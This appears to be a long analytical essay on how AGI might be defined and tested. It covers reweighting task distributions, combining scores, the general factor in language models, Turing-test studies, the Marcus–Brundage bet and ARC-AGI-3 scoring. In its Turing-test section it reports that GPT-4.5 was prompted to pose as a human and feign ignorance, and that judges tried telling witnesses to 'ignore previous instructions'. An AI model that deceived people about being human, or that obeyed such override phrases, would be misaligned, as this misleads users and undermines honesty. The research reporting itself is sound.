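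Majumdar's fragility result concerns smaller changes, which can start from any distribution and add weight to a task that the system fails. Once this task has more than *δ* of the total weight, the system fails too often to satisfy the breadth condition. The abstract describes the necessary change as "arbitrarily small", but the theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. If that rate is 5 per cent, more than 5 per cent of the weight has to go to the failed task.

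A system that already fails some tasks can lose its status more easily. If it fails on 2 per cent of tasks and the tolerance is 5 per cent, it will break the breadth condition if slightly more than 3 per cent of the weight moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. A smaller shift would not be enough, because moving 3 per cent of the weight adds at most three points to the failure rate. The narrower the margin between the failure rate and the tolerance, the smaller the change in weights needed to reverse the verdict, so a tester could report that margin along with the verdict.

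According to a related theorem, no system can be robust to every possible alteration of its tasks, but the proof works only if the definition allows no failures. Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly certify AGI in every case.

One reply to the relativity argument is that we should care about the distribution of tasks found in our world. Majumdar relies partly on "no free lunch" theorems, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. However, that average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that the tasks that matter in our universe are far from an even sample of all possible tasks. He also cites work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because the laws of physics tend to produce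 simple patterns, such as things being affected mainly by what is near them.

This is a good reason to ignore most imaginable tasks, but it doesn't determine how to weight the rest. For example, the laws of physics give no reason to count accountancy more or less than nursing. Wages or surveys of how people spend their time could supply weights, although the two would differ. A tester could try several reasonable sets of weights and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the tester needn't choose between them. Majumdar's framework allows this, since he accepts claims about a restricted class of distributions as long as the speaker specifies the class.

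### Averages, minimums and uneven machines

The rule for combining scores can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the tasks and the scores. System A scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while system B scores 70 in all ten. A has the higher average, by 81 to 70. But if a system's overall score is its lowest result, B ranks higher, by 70 to 0. If the pass mark for AGI were 75, A would pass using the average, but neither system would pass using the lowest result.

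The average also depends on the weights. If the tenth domain has a share *w* of the total weight, A's average is 90 × (1 − *w*), which falls below 70 once *w* exceeds two-ninths, or about 22 per cent. B's average stays at 70 whatever the weights. Someone who thinks the tenth domain matters as much as three of the others combined would give it a quarter of the weight and rank B first.

Majumdar proves that the lowest average anyone can get by reweighting a fixed list of tasks equals the system's lowest score on any single task. Scoring by the minimum therefore suits testers who can't agree on weights. If a system's lowest score is above the pass mark, its average is too, no matter how they weight the tasks.

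An average is fair only if strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. System A's average is the same whether its zero in the tenth domain is for writing music or for remembering what happened yesterday. A law firm loses nothing if A can't write music, but if A can't remember yesterday, it may be useless for any long case, even though its legal drafting is excellent.

The minimum has drawbacks too. Adding tasks to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a critic can fail any machine by finding one more task it can't do. This is one of Majumdar's reasons for preferring distributions. A single badly designed benchmark could also decide the result. And most people would fail a strict minimum, as they did in the earlier model of ten correlated abilities.

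A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Weak scores lower it more than they lower an ordinary average, and system A gets a 0. But the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If A improved from 0 to 10 in its weakest domain, its geometric mean would jump to about 72, ahead of B, even though A would still be nearly incapable in that domain.

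All these rules give B a score of 70 because its profile is level. A's score depends on the rule because its profile is jagged. Current AI models also have jagged profiles, as GPT-5's results on the ten-domain AGI score showed.

### The general factor in people and in models

People's test results are easier to combine because their scores on different mental tests are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this correlation to a general factor, *g*. Researchers measure *g* by giving many people a set of tests and finding the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this total typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. Totals from different sets of tests rank people almost identically, with correlations above 0.95, and they help predict job performance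 and educational attainment.

A single score is therefore a reasonable, if incomplete, summary of a person's mental abilities, whether or not *g* corresponds to anything in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that didn't require a central ability. Each test draws on many small mental processes, he suggested, and scores on different tests are correlated because the tests share some of those processes.

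To look for a similar factor in AI, Krakauer treated language models like people sitting a set of tests. He collected the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with data from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models that had results on five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

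Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data to compare, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the five core benchmarks. Part of the correlation came from progress over time, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the factor's share fell to 77 per cent. He cites an earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, in which the share was about 66 per cent.

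The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing models released at around the same time. The general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to companies designing increasingly different models, such as ones that specialise in code.

On a set of four benchmarks, the share was only 64 per cent for the four models released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separated long chains of reasoning from recall of knowledge. However, his statistical tests found no second factor in the larger samples and couldn't be run on the last four models. With so few models in each period, the evidence for a decline is suggestive at best.

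Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. When he removed it from the scores on the five core benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another.

But arithmetic alone would produce a figure close to that. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders then add up to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one elsewhere. If the remainders on all five benchmarks vary by the same amount, their average correlation must be −0.25. The average is therefore very weak evidence of a trade-off. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Remainders on competition mathematics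 and graduate-level science tended to rise and fall together, as did those on school arithmetic and programming.

Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show that a model was as general as a person. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in managing long projects. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number ranks the models in both domains, yet all three are very bad at long projects. A common factor among AI models can justify using a single score to compare them with each other, but not with people, whose strengths and weaknesses are in different places.

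### Is human intelligence general?

So far, "general" has meant having roughly the range of a human being. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the Goldfeder paper, rejects this definition. On a podcast in December 2025, he argued that people are highly specialised and feel general only because they don't notice the problems that are beyond them, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

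One of his examples is chess, which people play badly by machine standards because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is good compared with other people, but that it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him easily.

In another example, which Yampolskiy quotes from LeCun, a surgeon connects the roughly one million nerve fibres from each eye to the brain in a random but fixed order. No information would be lost, because each fibre would always carry the same point of the image. But LeCun is sure that a person who had the operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of a scene.

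Yampolskiy defines a system as generally intelligent only if it can learn anything that any other system can learn. Humans don't meet this definition, because machines can estimate someone's age and sex from a photograph of the retina, and he believes no human could learn to do that. An AGI would have to be able to do everything that any narrow AI can do, so Yampolskiy concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

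He also shows how much a very broad set of tasks can change the result. He argues that a system combining all the abilities machines had in 2020 would have performed better than any person on average across all possible problems. Few people would have called that system AGI, because it still could not have done many of the things an ordinary adult does every day.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system, like a Turing machine, can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately such systems.

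On its own, this argument is too broad, because it would also count a programmable calculator as generally intelligent. With unlimited time and memory, a calculator could run any learning program too. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's stronger argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt extraordinarily well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That range must be very wide if it includes calculus and aircraft design. Losing to a chess program shows that people have limits at chess, but they still learned the game and built a machine that plays it better.

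LeCun's nerve example shows that human vision isn't universal, but it doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow across real-world tasks. Neighbouring points in a real scene usually belong to the same object, so a brain that expects this is well suited to the problems it will meet. Reading a person's age from a retina is a better counterexample because it is a real task with possible medical uses.

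The best case for human generality is therefore comparative. People can't learn everything, but they can learn a far wider range of useful things than any other animal and, until recently, than any machine. That is enough for most definitions of AGI, which only require a machine to match people. If LeCun dislikes the word "general", the same threshold could be called human-level AI, and the test questions would stay the same. He and Hassabis disagreed less about the state of the technology than about the word. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

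Goldfeder and colleagues think the word matters because it encourages researchers to build machines that imitate people rather than machines for tasks people do badly. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

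This would reward learning, which a list of existing skills can miss, but the tester would still have to choose which new tasks to set. Goldfeder and colleagues say that OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing, but the list of important things to learn grows too.

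## Why has no pass-or-fail test settled the question?

Nobody would need to choose and weight hundreds of tasks if there were one task that only a generally intelligent machine could do. Alan Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950, is the oldest well-known candidate. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. If judges can't reliably tell them apart, the machine passes.

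Turing chose conversation because a judge can ask about almost anything, from chess to poetry, without a set list of topics. This works only if judges use that freedom. He suggested five minutes of questioning but didn't specify whether the judges and the human players should be experts or ordinary people.

Later proposals tested work instead of conversation. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs it could do acceptably. The machine would only have to perform well enough to keep the job, which is a lower standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, where AGI must outperform humans. But many jobs are physical, so the machine would need a body.

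Scientific American describes the coffee test, which people often credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Almost any adult could do this, but the test rests on the assumption that a machine would need to combine sight, movement and common sense about where people keep coffee filters. A company might instead train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee anywhere, and the robot would pass even if it could do nothing else. A machine that could run a hospital would fail if it had no arms.

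Ben Goertzel's robot college student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take classes as other students do and earn a degree. It is harder to pass with one trick, because the teachers set varied work over several years. However, it compares the machine with graduates, and many capable adults have no degree. It also assumes a degree shows much the same about a machine as about a person, but a person arrives at university already able to shop, keep appointments and make friends.

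### The three-party Turing test of 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first robust pass in Turing's original format, with a judge, a person and a machine. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge chatted with the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked which one was human. The median round had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

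Some models received background such as recent news and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, to answer mostly in fewer than five words, to leave out full stops and not to pretend to know much about the world. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked each machine over the real person, across 1,023 games.

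| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the actual human in almost three games out of four. Without the persona, its success rate halved. Whether the plain version passed depends on the pass mark, which Turing never set. He did predict that by about 2000 the average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Judges facing the plain GPT-4.5 were right 64 per cent of the time, which fulfils the prediction, though late, but is still better than guessing.

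If the pass mark is "no better than guessing", a machine can pass because the study was too small to detect a real difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This met the researchers' preregistered pass criterion, but the margin of error is so wide that the true rates could be about 64 per cent right and 28 per cent wrong.

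Jones and Bergen's result is much better supported. Their judges usually spotted ELIZA, so they could detect a poor imitation, and GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups.

### Why few people took the pass as proof of AGI

For decades, people considered passing the Turing test nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. But judges in 2025, who were free to ask anything, made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited writing style when explaining their verdicts.

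Judges were also more likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. A machine could therefore improve its chances by appearing ignorant, as the persona prompt instructed. ELIZA, which understands nothing, did slightly better than GPT-4o, partly because some judges thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Because the test can reward ignorance and rudeness, it doesn't rank machines by intelligence. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness.

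They argue that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because each game compares the machine with a real person, and the machine has to seem more human than that person, not just plausible. This would be a good reply if judges had weighed everything the witnesses could do, but when a judge decides by tone and punctuation, the machine only has to seem more human in those two ways.

Harder versions of the test might give a different result. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts. Experience with AI didn't consistently help their judges. The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a standard trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. But a developer could train a model to resist those tactics, which would make it better at seeming human without enabling it to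 do more kinds of work.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

A list of varied tasks is harder to pass with one narrow skill. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at 10:1 odds on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027. The tasks differ greatly in how many people can do them.

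| Who can do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Most adults | Follow the plot and characters of a new film; do the same with a new novel; pick up a new video game within hours and solve its puzzles |
| People with training | Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; write legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |
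| Very few people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize |

The first two rows contain only seven tasks, so completing eight of the ten requires at least one achievement at the level of a major prize. Readers objected to this when the bet appeared. One wrote that the prize-level tasks were verging on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

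Another reader pointed out that the bet didn't require repeated success, so a single legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases might count. A third noted that 10,000 lines of code could be a simple website or part of an operating system. When asked about ambiguous films, Marcus said the judges had broad discretion. That discretion lets them reject a fluke or a trivial program, but two panels could then reach different verdicts on the same machine.

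### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It concluded that no empirical test of AGI was generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

Its entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace test are both "prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. This requirement made more sense when programmers wrote a machine's rules by hand, because today's developers can't trace most of what a large model does. Marcus thinks that not knowing how Astra works is a reason to be less confident in what it can do, but under the Lovelace test it would count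 in Astra's favour if its designers didn't know either.

The AGI Society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only formalised and checked the proof. Similarly, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test with one prompt but did much worse with another, so its results are weak evidence of how Astra would do.

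| Test | Who sets the bar | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Whoever plays against the machine | Passed by GPT-4.5 with a persona; AGI Society cites earlier models, not Astra |
| Employment test | People who hold each job | Never run across all jobs |
| Coffee test | Almost any adult | Requires a robot, and Astra is software |
| Student test | University graduates | Takes years, and Astra was a few weeks old |
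| Ten tasks | From ordinary filmgoers to Nobel laureates | One or two done, by Marcus's count |

The best direct evidence of Astra's generality came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But the benchmark's makers said this didn't prove AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles aren't open-ended like the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

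In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed with them. He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the puzzles, an approach he had recommended for years. He thought the main unknown was how robust this ability would be elsewhere. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had been able to try the model before its release.

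Marcus gave two different counts for the ten tasks. On launch day he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. A few days later, Business Today reported his view that Astra met only one or two, still far short of eight. Those are most likely the video game and the translation of proofs, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on Navier–Stokes. Neither is a clear pass, because the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games and the bet requires a machine that can translate proofs in general, not just one.

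### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the definition that compares machines with a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The dates partly support him. He published the tasks almost two years before Astra and before that definition existed, so he didn't invent a harder test after a machine had passed the easier one. But Forrester is right that the tasks set a very high bar for AGI, and Marcus should explain why he chose the stricter of his two standards.

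The wider charge is that people redefine intelligence whenever machines catch up. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people reclassify an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it, to preserve the idea that humans are special. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, chess mattered less in discussions of intelligence, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test received little news coverage. A friend of the article's writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman.

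Another explanation extends Melanie Mitchell's point about the bar exam to chess, conversation and the other tasks. Success at these tasks was only ever evidence of general ability, and it turned out to be weaker evidence for machines than for people.

Suppose a tester is 10 per cent confident that a new machine is general before it takes an exam. The tester thinks a general machine would have a 90 per cent chance of passing and a narrow machine a 1 per cent chance, so a pass would raise the tester's confidence to about 91 per cent. If engineers then learn to build narrow machines that pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass would raise it from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent, even though the tester's definition of "general" hasn't changed.

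People revised their views in this way about Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to small movements that people made as he reached the right number. Pfungst showed that Hans had another way to get the answers, which didn't require changing the definition of arithmetic.

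Hofstadter's history supports this explanation for chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted his guess, so he had good reason to stop treating mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence, whatever he felt about human dignity.

It helps to check whether an objection is older than the machine's success. Jones and Bergen note that critics of the Turing test were already arguing in the 1960s that people are too easily impressed by simple systems, so this objection wasn't invented to dismiss GPT-4.5. Some demanding standards are old too. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Requiring AGI to maintain cars is therefore an old standard,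 and limiting AGI to work on a screen lowers it.

But an old objection could still come from pride. A better check would be to try the machine on other things that people who pass the test can usually do. If it failed many of them, critics would be right to discount the pass. If it could do nearly all of them and critics still demanded more, pride would be the better explanation, especially if most people couldn't meet the new demand either.

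To test whether pride affects how people judge machines, researchers could give two groups the same record of work and tell only one group that a machine produced it. A lower rating from that group would suggest prejudice, but only if the record covered a wide range of abilities. If it contained only an exam result, readers would have good reason to infer less about a machine's abilities than about a person's.

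For chess and the Turing test, the weaker-evidence explanation fits the record better, but critics should still say what would change their minds. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't show that a system was AGI, and compares bad measures of intelligence to measuring happiness by how often someone smiles. That is reasonable about any one benchmark. But a critic who rejects every test once a system passes it, and never describes one that would count, has made the claim "this is not AGI" impossible to refute.

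### Searching for something the machine can't do

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, and Shane Legg have each suggested a standard that critics could accept in advance. Under this standard, AGI has arrived when people who search hard can no longer find a task that is easy for ordinary people but that the machine can't do.

This test clearly settles most of the choices a definition must make. The comparison group is ordinary people, and the task set is anything they find easy. The combination rule is the strictest one, because a single confirmed failure is enough to fail the machine. That rule is fairer here than on a list of demanding tasks. A task counts only if ordinary people can do it, so a critic couldn't demand a Nobel Prize.

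The main advantage of an open-ended test over a fixed list is that developers can't prepare for tasks nobody has thought of yet. A robot built only to make coffee would fail if someone asked for toast. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" for the same reason. The judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it beforehand to the machine or to the human who takes the same test. The letter argues that this measures generality better than a predetermined set of questions. Like Turing's game, the test is open-ended, but it doesn't reward a machine for pretending to be a person, such as a teenager.

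ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC benchmarks, already runs a limited search of this kind. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that each generation expands on the one before because benchmarks must advance as AI does. The aim has always been to find something that people do easily and machines don't, although new versions may look like moved goalposts.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thinks a wider search would quickly find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found any. He gave no example, so this is only a prediction. Tying shoelaces would qualify if physical tasks count, so the rules must say whether they do. The rules should also exclude tasks that people find easy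 only because they are human, such as describing what hunger feels like, or the search would become a test of humanlikeness again.

Failing the test is much more conclusive than passing it, because searchers who find no failures may not have looked hard enough. If a machine fails 1 per cent of the tasks that people find easy, a random sample of 30 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of including none of those failures, and a sample of 300 still has about a 5 per cent chance. Skilled searchers should do better than random sampling because they look where machines tend to be weak, but nobody can calculate how much better.

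Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA suggests a remedy. The searchers could also examine an older model with known weaknesses, without being told which model was which. If they found failures in the old model within a day and none in the new one after three months, that would be some evidence that the new model lacks such failures. Their search would provide very little evidence if they also missed the old model's weaknesses.

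The developer shouldn't run the search for easy tasks that the model fails, because the developer would gain from stopping early. Committed sceptics shouldn't run it alone either, because they could always ask for more time. An independent body would need long access to a fixed version of the model, since the developer could otherwise patch each failure. It could pay searchers for every failure they found and have ordinary adults attempt the same tasks to confirm that they were easy. The developer and the sceptics would have to agree beforehand how long the search would last and how many times the model must fail a task for it to count.

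## What do scored benchmarks of general intelligence measure?

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a failing machine came to passing. A scored benchmark gives a number that can rise from one model to the next, so developers quote benchmarks in nearly every launch announcement. To interpret the number, readers need to know what earns points and how humans would score.

Three of the best-known benchmarks measure different qualities. The ten-domain AGI score measures breadth, ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to learn an unfamiliar game in few moves, and METR's time horizon measures the ability to finish long jobs. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes intelligence as a mixture of qualities, including knowledge, reasoning, the ability to learn new skills, and efficiency with limited resources. He thinks experts reach opposite verdicts on current AI partly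 because they look at different qualities and call all of them intelligence.

### A hundred points for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from more than a century of ability tests by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and those into narrower ones, such as rotating a shape in the mind.

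Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, split among its narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One adaptation test is a card-sorting task where the player must infer an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 scored 0 for adaptation.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
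|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and a third of that gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had no abilities to test.

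Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests include naming a person the model met yesterday, summarising the end of a novel the user showed it the day before, and repeating an address from earlier in the day. Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's internal settings, so it normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one. GPT-5 can work with a very long text within a conversation, but that ability counts towards its scores for reading and working memory.

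Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A developer can make up for the missing memory by feeding the model a long record of earlier work each time, but they argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They make the same objection to using search tools to mask a model's unreliable recall of facts.

Whether the zero is fair depends on what counts as part of the machine. Developers can let a model write notes in a file and read them the next day. If the aim is to diagnose the model itself, the notes should not count, just as a diary doesn't cure amnesia. But an employer would only care whether the whole system remembered the client's instructions.

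The weights are easier to criticise. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Simple and choice reaction times are together worth 2 points, the same as deduction. Few people would weight these abilities this way when deciding whether a machine could do a person's work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their equal weighting of the ten abilities is one of many reasonable schemes. If long-term memory storage had 30 per cent of the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. If memory storage were left out, the score would rise to 63.

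Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of ten scores, because a model can have a high total and no memory storage at all. The strictest rules for penalising uneven profiles, the minimum and the geometric mean, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and so fail to show two years of progress. A milder rule is to average the square roots of the ten scores and square the result, which gives GPT-4 about 15 per cent and GPT-5 about 49. GPT-5 then scores more than three times as high as GPT-4, compared with about twice as high on the original total.

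The table of scores doesn't include any human scores. A score of 100 means mastery of all ten abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a degree. Few adults are even average at everything, so many educated people would probably score below 100. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean it had 57 per cent of a typical graduate's ability.

The scheme specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Evaluators can therefore write new ones, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the project still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent is the score for GPT-5, which was released a year earlier, and not for GPT-6 Astra.

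### How the ARC-AGI-3 games work

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore tries to design benchmarks on which existing knowledge is useless, so that they measure how well a machine learns. In the first two versions, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, had to work out the rule that turned one grid into the other, and applied it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of the first version and scored 97 and 98 per cent.

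The third version replaced the grids with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games, 25 of which are public. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or, in some games, click a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine it with new ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic notions like objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that a million random moves wouldn't beat any level after the first.

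If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and a machine takes *a* moves, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this penalises exploration, because a machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. A machine that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A machine can earn a small bonus by beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

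Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, so the last level is worth 6/21 of the game's score, or about 29 per cent. A machine that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score the same 6/21, although it had completed half the game.

The testers stop a machine once it has used five times as many moves as a human on a level, to save money. A machine that finished every level just inside that limit would score only 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.5 per cent, which is far too low for extra moves alone to explain.

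momom2, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, objects that squaring punishes below-human performance for no reason and makes the score informative only near the human level. ARC Prize does give a reason. Without squaring, a machine that needed twice as many moves would get half the credit, and the foundation wants a clearer gap between that machine and one that learns like a person. The rule suits a test of human-like learning, but it makes early progress hard to see. A separate count of completed levels would show whether a machine was failing or just slow.

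The score counts only moves that affect the game, so extra thinking doesn't lower it. GPT-6 Astra needed little experience of the games, but its best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. ARC Prize estimates that human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Who are the humans in "100 per cent solvable"?

For the human baseline, ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, without instructions or a second attempt. ARC Prize paid participants at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

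ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, and revised or dropped the others. The claim "Humans can solve 100 per cent of the games" is therefore partly a result of how the games were chosen. momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers arranged the result they wanted. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published the rule and untrained people did finish every game it kept. But this doesn't show that a typical person could finish most of them.

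The baseline for each level is the median number of moves, counting only the people who completed that level. With an even number of people, it is the higher of the middle two counts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but that one lucky early choice could make this unreasonably hard to match.

In the same release's records for the 25 public games, people finished a game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent). All 10 people who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

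The 48 per cent figure for the average person comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI says it estimated the figure from the official gameplay logs, and reports it alongside its own models' scores on the public games. OpenAI doesn't show the calculation, and a low human score makes its models look better.

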